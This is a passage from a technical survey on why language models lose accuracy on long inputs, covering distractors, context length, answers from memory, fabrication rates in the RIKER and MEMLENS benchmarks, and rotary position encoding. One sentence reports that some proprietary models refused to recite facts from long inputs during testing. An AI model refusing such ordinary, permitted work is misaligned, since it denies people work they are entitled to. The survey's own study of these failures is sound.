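Distractors also shrink the margin by scoring almost as high as the evidence. Gao and colleagues kept the input length fixed and varied the share of hard distractors, which were passages on the question's topic that did not contain the answer. The rest of the input was either a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky or random passages from Wikipedia. They used 200 examples for each setting and shuffled the passages.

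At 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell steeply as hard distractors went from none to 10 per cent of the added text, and much more slowly after that. Gao and colleagues measure this with the ratio

(accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%).

On one set of questions, the first tenth of the distractors caused 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total drop in performance. If the decline had been steady, the share would have been 10%. The share varied between models and question sets, and in a few cases the first tenth did not reduce performance.

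The softmax function produces this shape. In Llama 3.1 8B, hard distractors scored only 2 to 3 points below the passage with the answer. They scored an average of 5.83 points above the repeated filler, so each of their tokens received about 340 times as much attention as a filler token. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the answer passage scores 9, hard distractors score 8 and easy ones score 1. With 100 easy distractors, the answer passage gets 97 per cent of the attention. Making ten of them hard cuts its share to 21 per cent, and making the other 90 hard cuts it only to 3 per cent.

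This matters even when a bundle of contracts contains only a few other notice periods. Length may add to the problem. Gao and colleagues cite tests by the company Chroma in which distractors did more harm in longer texts.

Deleting distractors also shortens the text, so Gao and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They cut two inputs from 131,000 tokens to 27,000. From the first, which started with 80 per cent hard distractors, they removed only hard distractors. From the second, which started with 20 per cent, they removed only random passages. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount for both inputs as they shrank to 47,000 tokens. Below that length, accuracy was higher on the first input, which had almost no hard distractors left by 27,000 tokens.

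The gain from deleting random passages is hard to explain by dilution. Accuracy rose even though the input kept about 26,000 tokens of hard distractors at every step. If random passages drew as little attention as the repeated filler, removing them should have made almost no difference. They may draw more attention than the filler, or length may reduce accuracy in some other way.

### Does length do harm by itself?

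In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether performance declined with longer inputs even when the model could find all the facts it needed. They took short problems, put the facts at the start of the input and the question at the end, and inserted essays between them. The problems covered school maths, multiple-choice questions, programming and sums of three variables chosen from a list of fifty. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question, and accepted only an exact copy.

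With essays added to bring the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, about as many as it did without the essays. But its accuracy on the problems dropped by 24.2 per cent.

Du and colleagues then removed other possible causes. They replaced the essays with blank spaces so that nothing would distract the model, but Llama 3.1 8B still lost 48 points on the variable sums at 30,000 spaces. When they moved the facts next to the question, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral 7B up to 17. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question. The input then differed from the short version only in the distance between the facts and the question.

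| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no gap → 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no gap → 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 97.0 → 47.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 |
| School maths | 86.1 → 66.5 | 64.5 → 49.4 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8 → 41.7 | 53.8 → 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 → 7.3 | 34.8 → 26.9 |

Dilution can't cause these losses, because masked tokens receive no attention. Du and colleagues instead suggest that models learn a bias from the positions they see in training, and that this bias depends on how a model encodes position. Masked input may also be unusual for a model. On programming, Llama lost 50 points with masked filler but only 19 with blank spaces, even though the spaces could draw attention away from the relevant text.

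"Perfect retrieval" slightly overstates the result. Reciting the facts exactly shows that the model can copy them when asked, but not that it used them while solving the problem. One of the paper's examples does show a model failing after it found the facts. With 25,000 spaces in the input, it correctly wrote that *x*₂ equals 100, then wrote that it lacked the value of *x*₂ and could not finish the sum.

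Having the model first recite the relevant part of the input, then answer from that recital alone, recovered most of the lost accuracy. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the input, this raised Mistral 7B's score on school maths from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent, compared with 70.6 per cent without the essays.

There is less evidence for proprietary models. Du and colleagues tested three of them using only blank spaces as filler, and did not test recitation because these models sometimes refused to recite from long inputs. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o's score fell by at most 7 points on any task, while Claude's fell by 68 points on the multiple-choice questions.

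*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* uses "retrieval" for a different step than this work does, which is why the two appear to contradict each other. In many systems, a search program picks passages from a large collection, and the model sees only those passages. The paper tests such a system with questions about 609 news articles, and most of the questions need two to four facts from different articles. Across 2,255 questions, the program's top ten passages included at least one needed fact 82 per cent of the time, but all the needed facts only 19 per cent of the time.

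The researchers gave 50 of these questions to three proprietary models, once with the ten passages and once with every relevant article plus 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in all. GPT-5 answered 60 per cent correctly from the passages and 86 per cent from the articles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 48 to 82 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash from 44 to 78 per cent. The comparison favoured the long input, because it always included the right articles, while the search program had to search all 609.

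| | Du and colleagues | *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* |
|---|---|---|
| What "retrieval" means | The model recites facts from its input | A search program picks passages for the model |
| Tasks | Maths, multiple choice, programming, sums | News questions that combine facts |
| Models | Two small open-weight models; three proprietary ones with blank spaces only | Three proprietary models; three open-weight ones on a larger sample |
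| What changes | Filler between the facts and the question | Whether the model gets search results or whole articles |
| Score with the needed facts alone | Yes | No |

The findings don't conflict, because Du and colleagues study how a model uses facts already in its input, while the other paper mainly studies whether a search program puts them there. The other paper's news test never gives a model only the facts it needs, so it can't show that 58,000 tokens of articles did no harm. In the same paper's cappuccino test, which used no search program, most models did worse on longer texts.

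A system can easily have both problems. Increasing the number of passages from four to 200 raised the share of the 50 questions for which the input contained every needed fact from 14 to 90 per cent, but it also lengthened the input to about 51,000 tokens. GPT-5 then answered more questions correctly, but the share of answers that were correct and cited all the supporting lines fell from 34 to 22 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that share fell from 26 to 12 per cent.

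The paper's test on scientific articles is fairer, because the search program and the long input used the same eleven articles. It also included questions that the articles could not answer. On 12 of these, GPT-5 correctly declined to answer once when it had all eleven articles and four times when it had three retrieved paragraphs. In a larger sample of 50, GLM-5.2 scored 50 per cent with the full articles and 68 per cent with the paragraphs. More text may give a model more material for a wrong answer, but Nemotron 3.5 did better with the full articles (53 per cent) than with the paragraphs (33 per cent).

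A user who pastes a whole contract into the prompt doesn't depend on a search program. The effect that Du and colleagues found may matter little if the user asks how long the notice period is, since the model only has to copy a number. It is more likely to matter when the model has to calculate the last day of supply after notice given on 3 March.

### Answers from memory

Given the full articles, GPT-5 answered 86 per cent of the news questions correctly, but it also cited every line supporting the answer for only 28 per cent. Some of the missing citations may be simple omissions, but a model can also answer from what it learned in training without using the evidence.

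Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, measured how much of a model's answer comes from the supplied text and how much from its memory. For their dataset, WikiAtomic, they broke 200 Wikipedia articles into sentences that each state a single fact. They gave nine models between 2 and 50 sentences about a topic with the prompt "With this information, tell me about [topic]." They then split each reply into single facts, used a language-inference program to check which ones followed from the supplied sentences, and counted the rest as memory. For example, GPT-4o received four facts about the Boeing 717 and added that the aircraft can carry up to 117 passengers.

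Given a text of 50 sentences, the models took an average of 67 per cent of the facts in a reply from the text and 33 per cent from memory. Eight of the models, both open-weight and proprietary, took between 66 and 72 per cent from the text. The exception was Phi-3, a small open-weight model, at 49 per cent.

The prompt didn't forbid outside knowledge, so this third is not an error rate. In a smaller test on 20 topics, Tao and colleagues told the models to use only the provided context, and very little came from memory. A user who wants answers strictly from a contract should therefore say so in the prompt.

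In tests on WikiAtomic, the share of models' answers that came from memory fell from 44 per cent with 10 sentences of context to 33 per cent with 30 or more. The facts that models added from memory also became more accurate when checked against Wikipedia. However, all the extra sentences were about the topic, and even 50 sentences come to only a few hundred words. The results may not apply to a sixty-page bundle, where most of the added facts are irrelevant.

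The models also drew mainly on the first half of the longer contexts. This may be due to content rather than position, because Tao and colleagues kept the sentences in their original order and Wikipedia articles tend to open with the most important facts.

It is easier to tell whether a model is answering from memory or from the text when the two disagree. In one test, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* added false statements to the text, such as that black coffee contains steamed milk, and asked questions whose answers depended on them. GLM-5.2 answered 79 per cent correctly when the added statements were true and 72 per cent when they were false. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 28 to 8 per cent.

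None of these tests directly shows whether models rely more on memory as the amount of irrelevant text increases. The closest evidence is from Hsieh and colleagues, who found that Yi-34B's question-answering score fell towards its score with no text. A model in that state can still answer many general-knowledge questions correctly. But it has no memory of a private supply contract, so when asked about the notice period, it may give one that is common in other contracts, such as 30 days.

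## How the decline varies with size and family among open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish parameter counts, so testers can compare accuracy loss on long texts across model sizes. Larger models generally lose less, especially within one family, but losses can differ by more than 20 points between models of nearly equal size. Most of the evidence comes from RIKER, a test Roig ran on 35 open-weight models from seven families.

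### How RIKER works

Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an AI vendor, but none of the models tested is Kamiwaza's. RIKER uses a program to generate documents from templates and a database of invented people, properties and companies. The right answer to every question is therefore known in advance, and no model can have learned the answers in training.

An earlier paper, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026), describes the documents, which are leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. They share the same set of characters, so the agent who closed a lease may also appear in a field report and an evaluation. The shortest text in that paper contained 110 documents and the longest 637.

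RIKER includes single-document questions, unanswerable questions (here called probes), and aggregation questions. Aggregation questions, such as how many leases a landlord has, require combining information from several documents.

Roig tested all 35 models at 32,000 tokens, 26 of them at 128,000 and 11 at 200,000, depending on their context windows. The study ran each model eight times at each of four temperature settings and used 172 billion tokens in total.

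RIKER starts at 32,000 tokens, or about 24,000 words, so it mostly measures what happens beyond the range from 1,000 to 30,000 words. It lengthens the text by using more documents of the same kinds, which adds distractors such as the rents in other leases. The questions change with the documents too, so a lower score can reflect more distractors or different questions as well as greater length.

### The drop from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens

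The table shows ten of the 26 models, in order of total size. Accuracy covers all three kinds of question, and declining to answer a probe counts as correct.

| Model | Total parameters (active) | Accuracy, 32K → 128K | Change in points | Fabrication rate, 32K → 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1B | 24.8 → 28.6 | +3.8 | 47.5 → 28.3 |
| Qwen3 4B 2507 | 4B | 79.4 → 59.6 | −19.8 | 25.9 → 31.1 |
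| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 54.1 → 44.2 | −10.0 | 40.0 → 32.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 69.8 → 42.1 | −27.7 | 53.0 → 56.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | 66.6 → 38.4 | −28.3 | 41.7 → 53.9 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 80B (3B) | 93.9 → 87.9 | −6.0 | 7.0 → 8.0 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 106B (12B) | 92.5 → 72.0 | −20.5 | 3.4 → 12.4 |
| GLM 4.5 | 355B (32B) | 97.4 → 87.4 | −10.0 | 1.3 → 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 84.8 → 58.3 | −26.5 | 26.5 → 30.6 |
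| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671B (37B) | 95.5 → 90.5 | −5.0 | 6.4 → 7.7 |

The median drop was 10.4 points. Both extremes were Llama models. The 1B model gained 3.8 points, and Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. Roig attributes the gain to noise. The 1B model answered only 15 per cent of single-document questions correctly at 32,000 tokens, and its fabrication rate fell on the longer text, so it may have gained points by declining to answer more often.

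The larger Llama 3.1 models declined far more than the 8B model, which seems to be evidence against any benefit from size. Roig's earlier paper helps explain this because it reports results for each kind of question separately at both context lengths, using a single temperature.

| Model | Single-document questions, 32K → 128K | Aggregation questions, 32K → 128K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.5 → 51.1 | 31.3 → 16.0 |
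| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.0 → 65.2 | 56.0 → 17.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.1 → 69.9 | 70.5 → 26.6 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 91.4 → 94.0 | 92.6 → 80.8 |
| GLM 4.5 | 93.6 → 94.8 | 94.6 → 68.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.5 → 94.0 | 80.4 → 72.0 |

On single-document questions, the 405B model declined slightly less than the two smaller ones. The larger Llama models declined more overall because they started out much better at aggregation and lost most of that ability, while the 8B model could hardly do it to begin with.

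Most of the other models also lost less accuracy on single-document questions than on aggregation. Across the 24 models that the earlier paper tested at both lengths, the median loss was about 3 points on single-document questions and 22 on aggregation. Ten models did better on single-document questions at 128,000 tokens, perhaps because the questions in that set were easier. Aggregation would get harder in any case, because there are more leases to find and count. Someone who wants one clause from a long bundle can therefore expect a smaller decline than the one in RIKER's overall scores.

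The figures give limited support to Roig's claim that rising fabrication drives much of the decline. The fabrication rate rose in 19 of the 26 models, and the median change was an increase of less than 3 points. Probes make up about a third of the overall score at 32,000 tokens, so a rise of that size explains only about one point of a typical ten-point drop. Rising fabrication matters more for a few models, including GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.3 70B.

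Some models still score well at 128,000 tokens but do much worse at 200,000. GLM 4.6 scored 93 per cent at 32,000 tokens, 86 per cent at 128,000 and 38 per cent at 200,000, while its fabrication rate rose from 7 to 14 to 72 per cent. Qwen3 Next still scored 83 per cent at 200,000 tokens, with a fabrication rate of 11 per cent. The 11 models tested at that length scored an average of 23.9 points lower than they did at 32,000 tokens.

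### Why good retrieval does not prevent fabrication

At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 89.95 per cent of single-document questions correctly but invented an answer to 53.04 per cent of the probes. At the best temperature for each score, Llama and GLM 4.5 Air both answered 90 to 91 per cent of the single-document questions correctly, but Llama fabricated answers to 50 per cent of the probes and GLM 4.5 Air to 3 per cent.

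A model that always reports the closest match it finds will do well on single-document questions. To handle a probe, a model has to recognise that the closest match is not an answer, for example because the only pet deposit in the text belongs to another lease.

Roig suspects that developers of the models with low fabrication rates trained them specifically to decline. Better retrieval alone would not produce that behaviour.

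### What temperature changes

Roig compared four temperatures across 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware. A temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60 per cent of them, while one of the three higher settings gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53 per cent. Roig takes the second figure as a reason not to default to zero. But if temperature made no difference, one of the higher settings would give the lowest fabrication rate about 75 per cent of the time, because they make up three of the four settings. By that standard, zero did better than chance on both measures.

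At 32,000 tokens, a model's accuracy typically differed by about 2 points between its best and worst temperatures, though the difference reached nearly 8 points for Llama 3.1 405B. Choosing a different temperature could not close the gaps between the models in the table.

Temperature has a clearer effect on endless repetition. At temperature zero, a model that starts repeating a phrase may never stop. With 128,000 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 8B ran on until it was cut off in 14 per cent of its answers at temperature zero, but in only 2 per cent at temperature one. For GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, the rates were 2.6 and 0.05 per cent. Few models did this at 32,000 tokens. Some of the decline measured at temperature zero may therefore come from runaway answers, which a user would notice at once.

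Preventing repetition does not necessarily restore accuracy. In Roig's earlier paper, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 nearly eliminated GLM 4.6's endless answers at 200,000 tokens, but the model's accuracy fell from 37 to 27 per cent.

### Does family matter more than size?

Roig concludes that a model's family predicts its resistance to fabrication better than its size does. The main example is Llama 3.1, whose 405B model reportedly fabricates at a rate similar to the 8B model's. The table gives each model's lowest fabrication rate at any temperature on texts of 32,000 tokens.

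| Family | Fabrication rate by total size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 40%; 70B: 50%; 405B: 27% |
| Qwen3, first release | 4B: 57%; 8B: 27%; 14B: 21%; 32B: 21% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 30B: 40%; 480B: 12% |
| Granite 4.0 | 3B: 53%; 7B: 78%; 32B: 43% |
| GLM 4.5 | 106B (Air): 3%; 355B: 1% |

The largest model in each family has or ties for the lowest rate. Llama 3.1 405B is 13 points better than the 8B model, though the two are hardly comparable. Only the 70B model's position is odd, and that may be partly chance. The published percentages imply about 126 probes at this length, so a rate of 40 or 50 per cent has a margin of error of about nine points. In Roig's earlier paper, the three rates fell with size, from 62.5 to 39.8 to 21.6 per cent, but that test had only about 11 probes.

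The choice of probes can change the result substantially. The earlier paper tested Llama 3.1 70B twice on the same documents at 128,000 tokens, and the model fabricated on 53 per cent of the probes in the main test and 39 per cent in a larger set. Qwen3 Next fabricated more often on the larger set, at 20 per cent compared with 10 per cent in the main test.

Larger models also tend to fabricate less across Roig's whole group of 35. The rank correlation between total parameters and fabrication rate is about −0.6, where −1 means one ranking reverses the other, 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they agree completely.

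That figure does not separate the effect of size from that of family either. The smallest GLM model in the study has 106 billion parameters, so RIKER can't show whether a small GLM model would also fabricate rarely. The families also differ in age. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, while GLM 4.5, Qwen3 Next and DeepSeek V3.1 came out in 2025.

Successive versions of one model give a cleaner comparison, because size stays the same while the training changes. DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 both have 671 billion parameters, but the lowest fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens was 26 per cent for V3 and 6 per cent for V3.1. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, overall accuracy fell by 11 points for V3 and 5 points for V3.1. The July 2025 update of Qwen3 4B cut its fabrication rate from 57 to 25 per cent. Later versions can also fabricate more, as the rate rose from 1 per cent in GLM 4.5 to 7 per cent in GLM 4.6 and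 16 per cent in GLM 4.7. A model's family is therefore a poor guide to its factual consistency unless the version is also known.

Model size predicts decline less well than it predicts fabrication. Across the 26 models, the rank correlation between total parameters and the share of accuracy they kept at 128,000 tokens is about 0.3, or 0.4 without Llama 3.2 1B. The correlation is close to zero for active parameters, largely because the dense Llama models have the most active parameters and lost the largest share of their accuracy.

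All these scores somewhat overstate the models' performance. Roig used the best temperature and hardware for each model at each length, so the scores compared to measure a decline may come from different settings. This selection also favors models whose scores vary more.

A separate test on natural documents supports the view that size is not the main factor. In *LongBench Pro*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) evaluated 46 models on 1,500 English and Chinese tasks of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. They conclude that training for long contexts improves scores more than adding parameters does. They also sorted the models into three tiers by overall score. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3 8B were in the lowest tier, while the July 2025 version of Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer and much smaller model than Llama 3.1 405B, was in the middle tier. These tiers reflect average scores rather than decline with context length.

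### Size and retained accuracy in vision-language models

Size looks more important in *MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of models that read images as well as text. It has 789 questions about long conversations between a user and an assistant. The researchers keep the passages and pictures that hold the answer the same and add other conversations on related topics to reach 32,000, 64,000 or 128,000 tokens. This isolates length better than RIKER does, although images make up much of the token count and reading them is a large part of the task.

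For 22 open-weight models, Ren and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.62 between size and the share of accuracy kept when context grows from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Their published scores appear to give about 0.8 for total parameters and 0.5 for active parameters instead. Either way, larger models tend to keep more of their accuracy, and total parameters are the better predictor, as in RIKER.

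However, 15 of the 22 models belong to Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 families, so the correlation is weaker evidence about open-weight models in general than it would be if the 22 models were unrelated. The next table covers the standard "Instruct" version of Qwen3-VL. The researchers had removed the evidence from 90 questions, and the last column gives the share of these that the model failed to decline.

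| Size (active) | Accuracy, 32K → 128K | Share kept | Fabrication rate, 32K → 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 36.9 → 26.1 | 71% | 28 → 52 |
| 4B | 44.2 → 28.1 | 64% | 8 → 50 |
| 8B | 49.2 → 34.7 | 71% | 10 → 33 |
| 30B (3B) | 55.0 → 44.2 | 80% | 7 → 37 |
| 235B (22B) | 53.2 → 47.7 | 90% | 2 → 8 |

At 32,000 tokens, the models from 4B upwards had similar fabrication rates. At 128,000 tokens, the rates ranged from 8 to 50 per cent, so testing only the shorter conversations would have missed most of the benefit of size. Some of the 235B model's advantage may come from a general tendency to decline questions. At 32,000 tokens, it attempted only 79 per cent of answerable questions, compared with 97 per cent for the 30B model.

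Ren and colleagues also argue that family matters, because Qwen3.5 122B lost 13 points and Qwen3-VL 235B lost fewer than 6. But the second model has about twice as many parameters, both total and active, although they describe the two as roughly matched in scale. It is fairer to compare two models with 27 billion parameters each. Qwen3.5 27B kept 77 per cent of its accuracy, and Google's Gemma 3 27B kept 69 per cent. That 8-point gap is smaller than the gap between Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.5 4B, which kept only 57 per cent.

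Training can make as much difference as size. Qwen3-VL also comes in a "Thinking" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The 235B Thinking model kept 72 per cent of its accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for the Instruct model of the same size. At 4B, the Thinking model kept 41 per cent and the Instruct model 64 per cent. At 30B, however, the Thinking model kept slightly more than the Instruct model.

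A model family that does well on one test may not do well on another. GLM 4.5 and GLM 4.5 Air had the lowest fabrication rates in RIKER at 32,000 tokens. GLM-4.6V, a 106-billion-parameter vision model from the same developer, failed to decline 7 per cent of MEMLENS's unanswerable questions at 32,000 tokens and 70 per cent at 128,000.

### Shorter inputs

Model size may matter differently below 32,000 tokens, a range that neither RIKER nor MEMLENS tests. In the RULER scores that Hsieh and colleagues published, Llama 3.1 8B lost 8 points between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, the range that matters for a sixty-page document, while the 70B model lost only 2. From 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the 8B model lost 10 points and the 70B model lost 28, almost the same as in RIKER.

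Small models also differ on RULER. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) finds that Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B were highly accurate and declined only to a limited extent as inputs grew longer. Other models it tested scored well on short inputs but declined considerably more.

The most detailed evidence on shorter texts comes from a fact-checking study, *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025). It gave five open-weight models claims from three public collections and asked whether the evidence supported or refuted each one. It placed the evidence at 11 depths in a Wikipedia text about llamas, at total lengths of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens (1,500 to 12,000 words). In two extra runs, the models saw either the claim alone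 or the claim and evidence without the llama text.

Accuracy generally fell as the text got longer. The table shows results for FEVEROUS, one of the three collections, with the evidence 80 per cent of the way through the text. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

| Model | Claim alone | Evidence, no filler | Best length | Worst length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 82% | 63% (2K) | 53% (16K) |
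| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 76% | 59% (2K) | 47% (16K) |
| Qwen3 8B | 61% | 81% | 66% (2K) | 53% (4K) |
| Qwen3 32B | 64% | 82% | 82% (16K) | 73% (4K) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 82% | 83% (2K) | 70% (8K) |

Without filler, the three smaller models used the evidence nearly as well as the two larger ones. With about 2,000 tokens of text, the smaller models' accuracy had already dropped by 15 to 19 points. At their worst lengths, all three did worse than they did with no evidence, while the larger models always stayed above that level. At this depth, size mattered more than family, because the small models resembled each other more than they resembled the larger model from their family.

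Averaged over all depths, Qwen3 32B was the steadiest of the five models across context lengths, although Llama 3.1 70B has more than twice as many parameters. Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that larger models within a family are more robust to where the evidence is, but that design and training may matter as much as size when comparing different families.

Averaged over all depths, both Qwen3 models dipped at about 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how these models distribute attention or how their developers trained them at particular lengths. They used only one filler text, so something in that text could also be responsible. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation because two of the three collections supplied about 4,000 claims each.

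Comparing only two lengths could mislead. Qwen3 32B scores higher at 16,000 tokens than at any other length in the table, so comparing its short-text and long-text scores would show no decline and would miss the drop to 73 per cent at 4,000 tokens (about 3,000 words).

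## How architecture and training set the usable context length

Two models with the same number of parameters can lose very different amounts of accuracy on a 30,000-word text. They may differ in how they represent the distance between words, how much of the text each layer can access, or how long their training texts were. Developers of open-weight models usually publish these details, so researchers can test the effect of each one.

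### How rotary encoding represents distance

To score an earlier token, an attention head turns the current token into a list of numbers called a query and the earlier token into a list called a key. It then multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products. This calculation does not include the tokens' positions, so nearly all open-weight models add them with rotary position encoding (RoPE).

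A typical query or key has 128 numbers. RoPE groups them into 64 pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Since queries and keys rotate alike, the score depends on the distance between two tokens and not on their places in the text. Each pair has its own speed. In the notation of Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, pair *i*, counting from 0, makes a full turn every

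λᵢ = 2π · *b*^(2*i*/*D*) tokens,

where *D* is 128 and *b*, the base, was originally 10,000. The fastest pair needs about 6 tokens for a turn and the slowest about 54,000.

Llama 2 was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, over which its slowest pair of numbers turns only 27 degrees. In *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023) calculate that 92 of the 128 numbers complete at least one full turn in that distance and 36 do not. If the 45-day clause is 40,000 tokens before the question, the fast pairs only repeat angles that were common in training, but the slowest pair turns 265 degrees, an angle it never reached in training. The attention scores then leave their usual range, and the model's predictions get much worse.

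Raising the base slows the slow pairs far more than the fast ones. (Developers often call *b* the "base frequency", although a higher value means slower rotation.) For Llama 2, Liu and colleagues estimate that a short period of further training with a new base β extends the range to

2π · β^(92/128) tokens,

or about 129,000 tokens for a base of 1,000,000.

Lowering the base to 500 also extended the range, even though it makes the pairs rotate faster. At that base, every pair completes a turn within 4,096 tokens, so longer distances produce no new angles. This suggests that unfamiliar angles cause the problem, not fast rotation itself. However, Liu and colleagues measured next-token prediction in books, which often depends on nearby text, so a model could do well on their test and still miss a distant clause.

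YaRN adjusts each pair according to how far it turned in training. To extend Llama 2's context length 16-fold, to about 65,000 tokens, it slows the 18 pairs that never completed a turn by a factor of 16. It leaves the 21 fastest pairs unchanged, because the model relies on them to distinguish neighbouring tokens, and partly slows the 25 in between. It also multiplies all attention scores by about 1.6, which widens the gaps between them and so counteracts some of the dilution in long texts.

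| Setting for Llama 2 | Full turn of the slowest pair | Its angle at 40,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original base, 10,000 | 54,000 tokens | 265° |
| Base of 1,000,000 | 5.1 million tokens | 3° |
| YaRN, stretched 16 times | 870,000 tokens | 17° |

Both remedies bring the slowest pair back under the 27 degrees it covered in training. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), a report on a Huawei model, found that they work about equally well with the right settings, which take trial and error to find. Its developers chose the bases that did best on needle tests, 1.6 million for 32,000 tokens and 25.6 million for 128,000. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) reports that keeping Llama 3's base of 500,000 while extending the model to 64,000 tokens clearly hurt performance, and the researchers settled on a base of 8 million.

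Stretching can also reduce accuracy on short inputs. After a 32-fold extension with YaRN, Llama 2 13B scored 51.9 on the knowledge test MMLU, down from 55.8, although Peng and colleagues describe the losses across their short tests as minimal. They also warn that a fixed stretch can lower performance on texts that fit within the original range. That would lower a model's score at 1,000 words, making its decline by 30,000 words look smaller.

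### Retrieval heads

The slow pairs also matter for finding facts. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, studied retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy information from earlier in the text. Bayram hid a random five-character passphrase in passages from old books and counted a head as a retrieval head if its strongest attention fell on the passphrase in more than a tenth of the samples. Retrieval heads made up 4 to 9 per cent of the heads in four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

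Switching off the 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 7B cut accuracy from 100 per cent to zero, while switching off 87 other randomly chosen heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5 7B, switching off 58 retrieval heads cut accuracy to 58 per cent, so other parts of that model could apparently do some of the retrieval.

Bayram then kept OLMo-2's 30 strongest retrieval heads running but set some of their 128 dimensions to zero. At 4,096 tokens, zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions lowered accuracy to 88.5 per cent, and zeroing the 32 slowest lowered it to 17.5 per cent. Zeroing 32 random dimensions left it at 98 per cent.

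Bayram concludes that retrieval depends on the slow dimensions because they carry long-range position. But with OLMo-2's base of 500,000, the 32 slowest dimensions turn less than 13 degrees over 4,096 tokens, so they carry almost no information about distance. Retrieval may instead depend on them because they let a question match a passage equally well whether it is near or far. Under either explanation, a model undertrained in these dimensions is likely to have trouble with distant facts.

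The study used only needle tests, mostly at about 3,000 words, so it doesn't show how much of the decline at 30,000 words comes from these heads. In one run with Qwen2.5 7B, removing the 16 slowest dimensions did slightly more harm at 8,192 tokens than at 4,096.

### What each training stage can leave weak

Most training uses short sequences because the computation attention requires grows with the square of the sequence length, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen3 models trained on about 35 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096 tokens, then on hundreds of billions in sequences of 32,768. The longer sequences therefore supplied less than 3 per cent of the training tokens.

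The first stage of training gives a model few examples of tokens that are far apart. A sequence of *L* tokens contains *L* − *t* pairs of tokens that are *t* apart, so in a sequence of 2,048 tokens a distance of 1 occurs 2,047 times and a distance of 2,047 occurs once. Many training texts are also shorter than the sequence limit. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted the distances in a large public training set, with sequences cut to 2,048 tokens. Distances in the top quarter of the range made up less than 5 per cent of the total.

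An and colleagues trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters, one on sequences of 2,048 tokens and one on sequences of 4,096. To pass their test at a given length, a model had to find at least two of four hidden numbers. The model trained on longer sequences passed at 1,400 tokens after training on 400 billion tokens, while the other needed about a trillion. The two models' results nearly matched when compared by how often each had been trained on a given distance between tokens. How often a model is trained on the relevant distance seems to matter more than the maximum sequence length.

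The long stage adds that practice, but its sequences may be too short, or developers may judge progress with too easy a test. Qwen3's long stage uses sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, or about 25,000 words, so a 30,000-word text is longer than any of them. Llama 3 405B's developers raised its context length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six steps, using about 800 billion training tokens. They moved to the next length once the model had recovered its scores on short texts and could solve needle tests perfectly. But RULER showed that a model can pass a plain needle test and still do badly on harder tasks.

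An and colleagues replaced token distances that were rare in training with common ones while the model was running. This raised the long-text scores of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B by more than 10 points without retraining. The models evidently already had some ability to use distant text, but their position encoding kept them from using it.

Instruction tuning usually comes last and teaches a model to answer questions, follow instructions and decline when it should. Most of the example conversations are short, so a model could learn to say that a two-page contract has no notice period without learning to do the same for a sixty-page one. An and colleagues also attribute the shortage of long distances to this stage, but their training experiments cover only the first stage. Instruction tuning can also come earlier. AMD's *Instella* (2025) started its long-context training from an already instruction-tuned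 model, and raised the base from 10,000 to 514,640 and then to about 3.7 million.

### The OlmPool experiments

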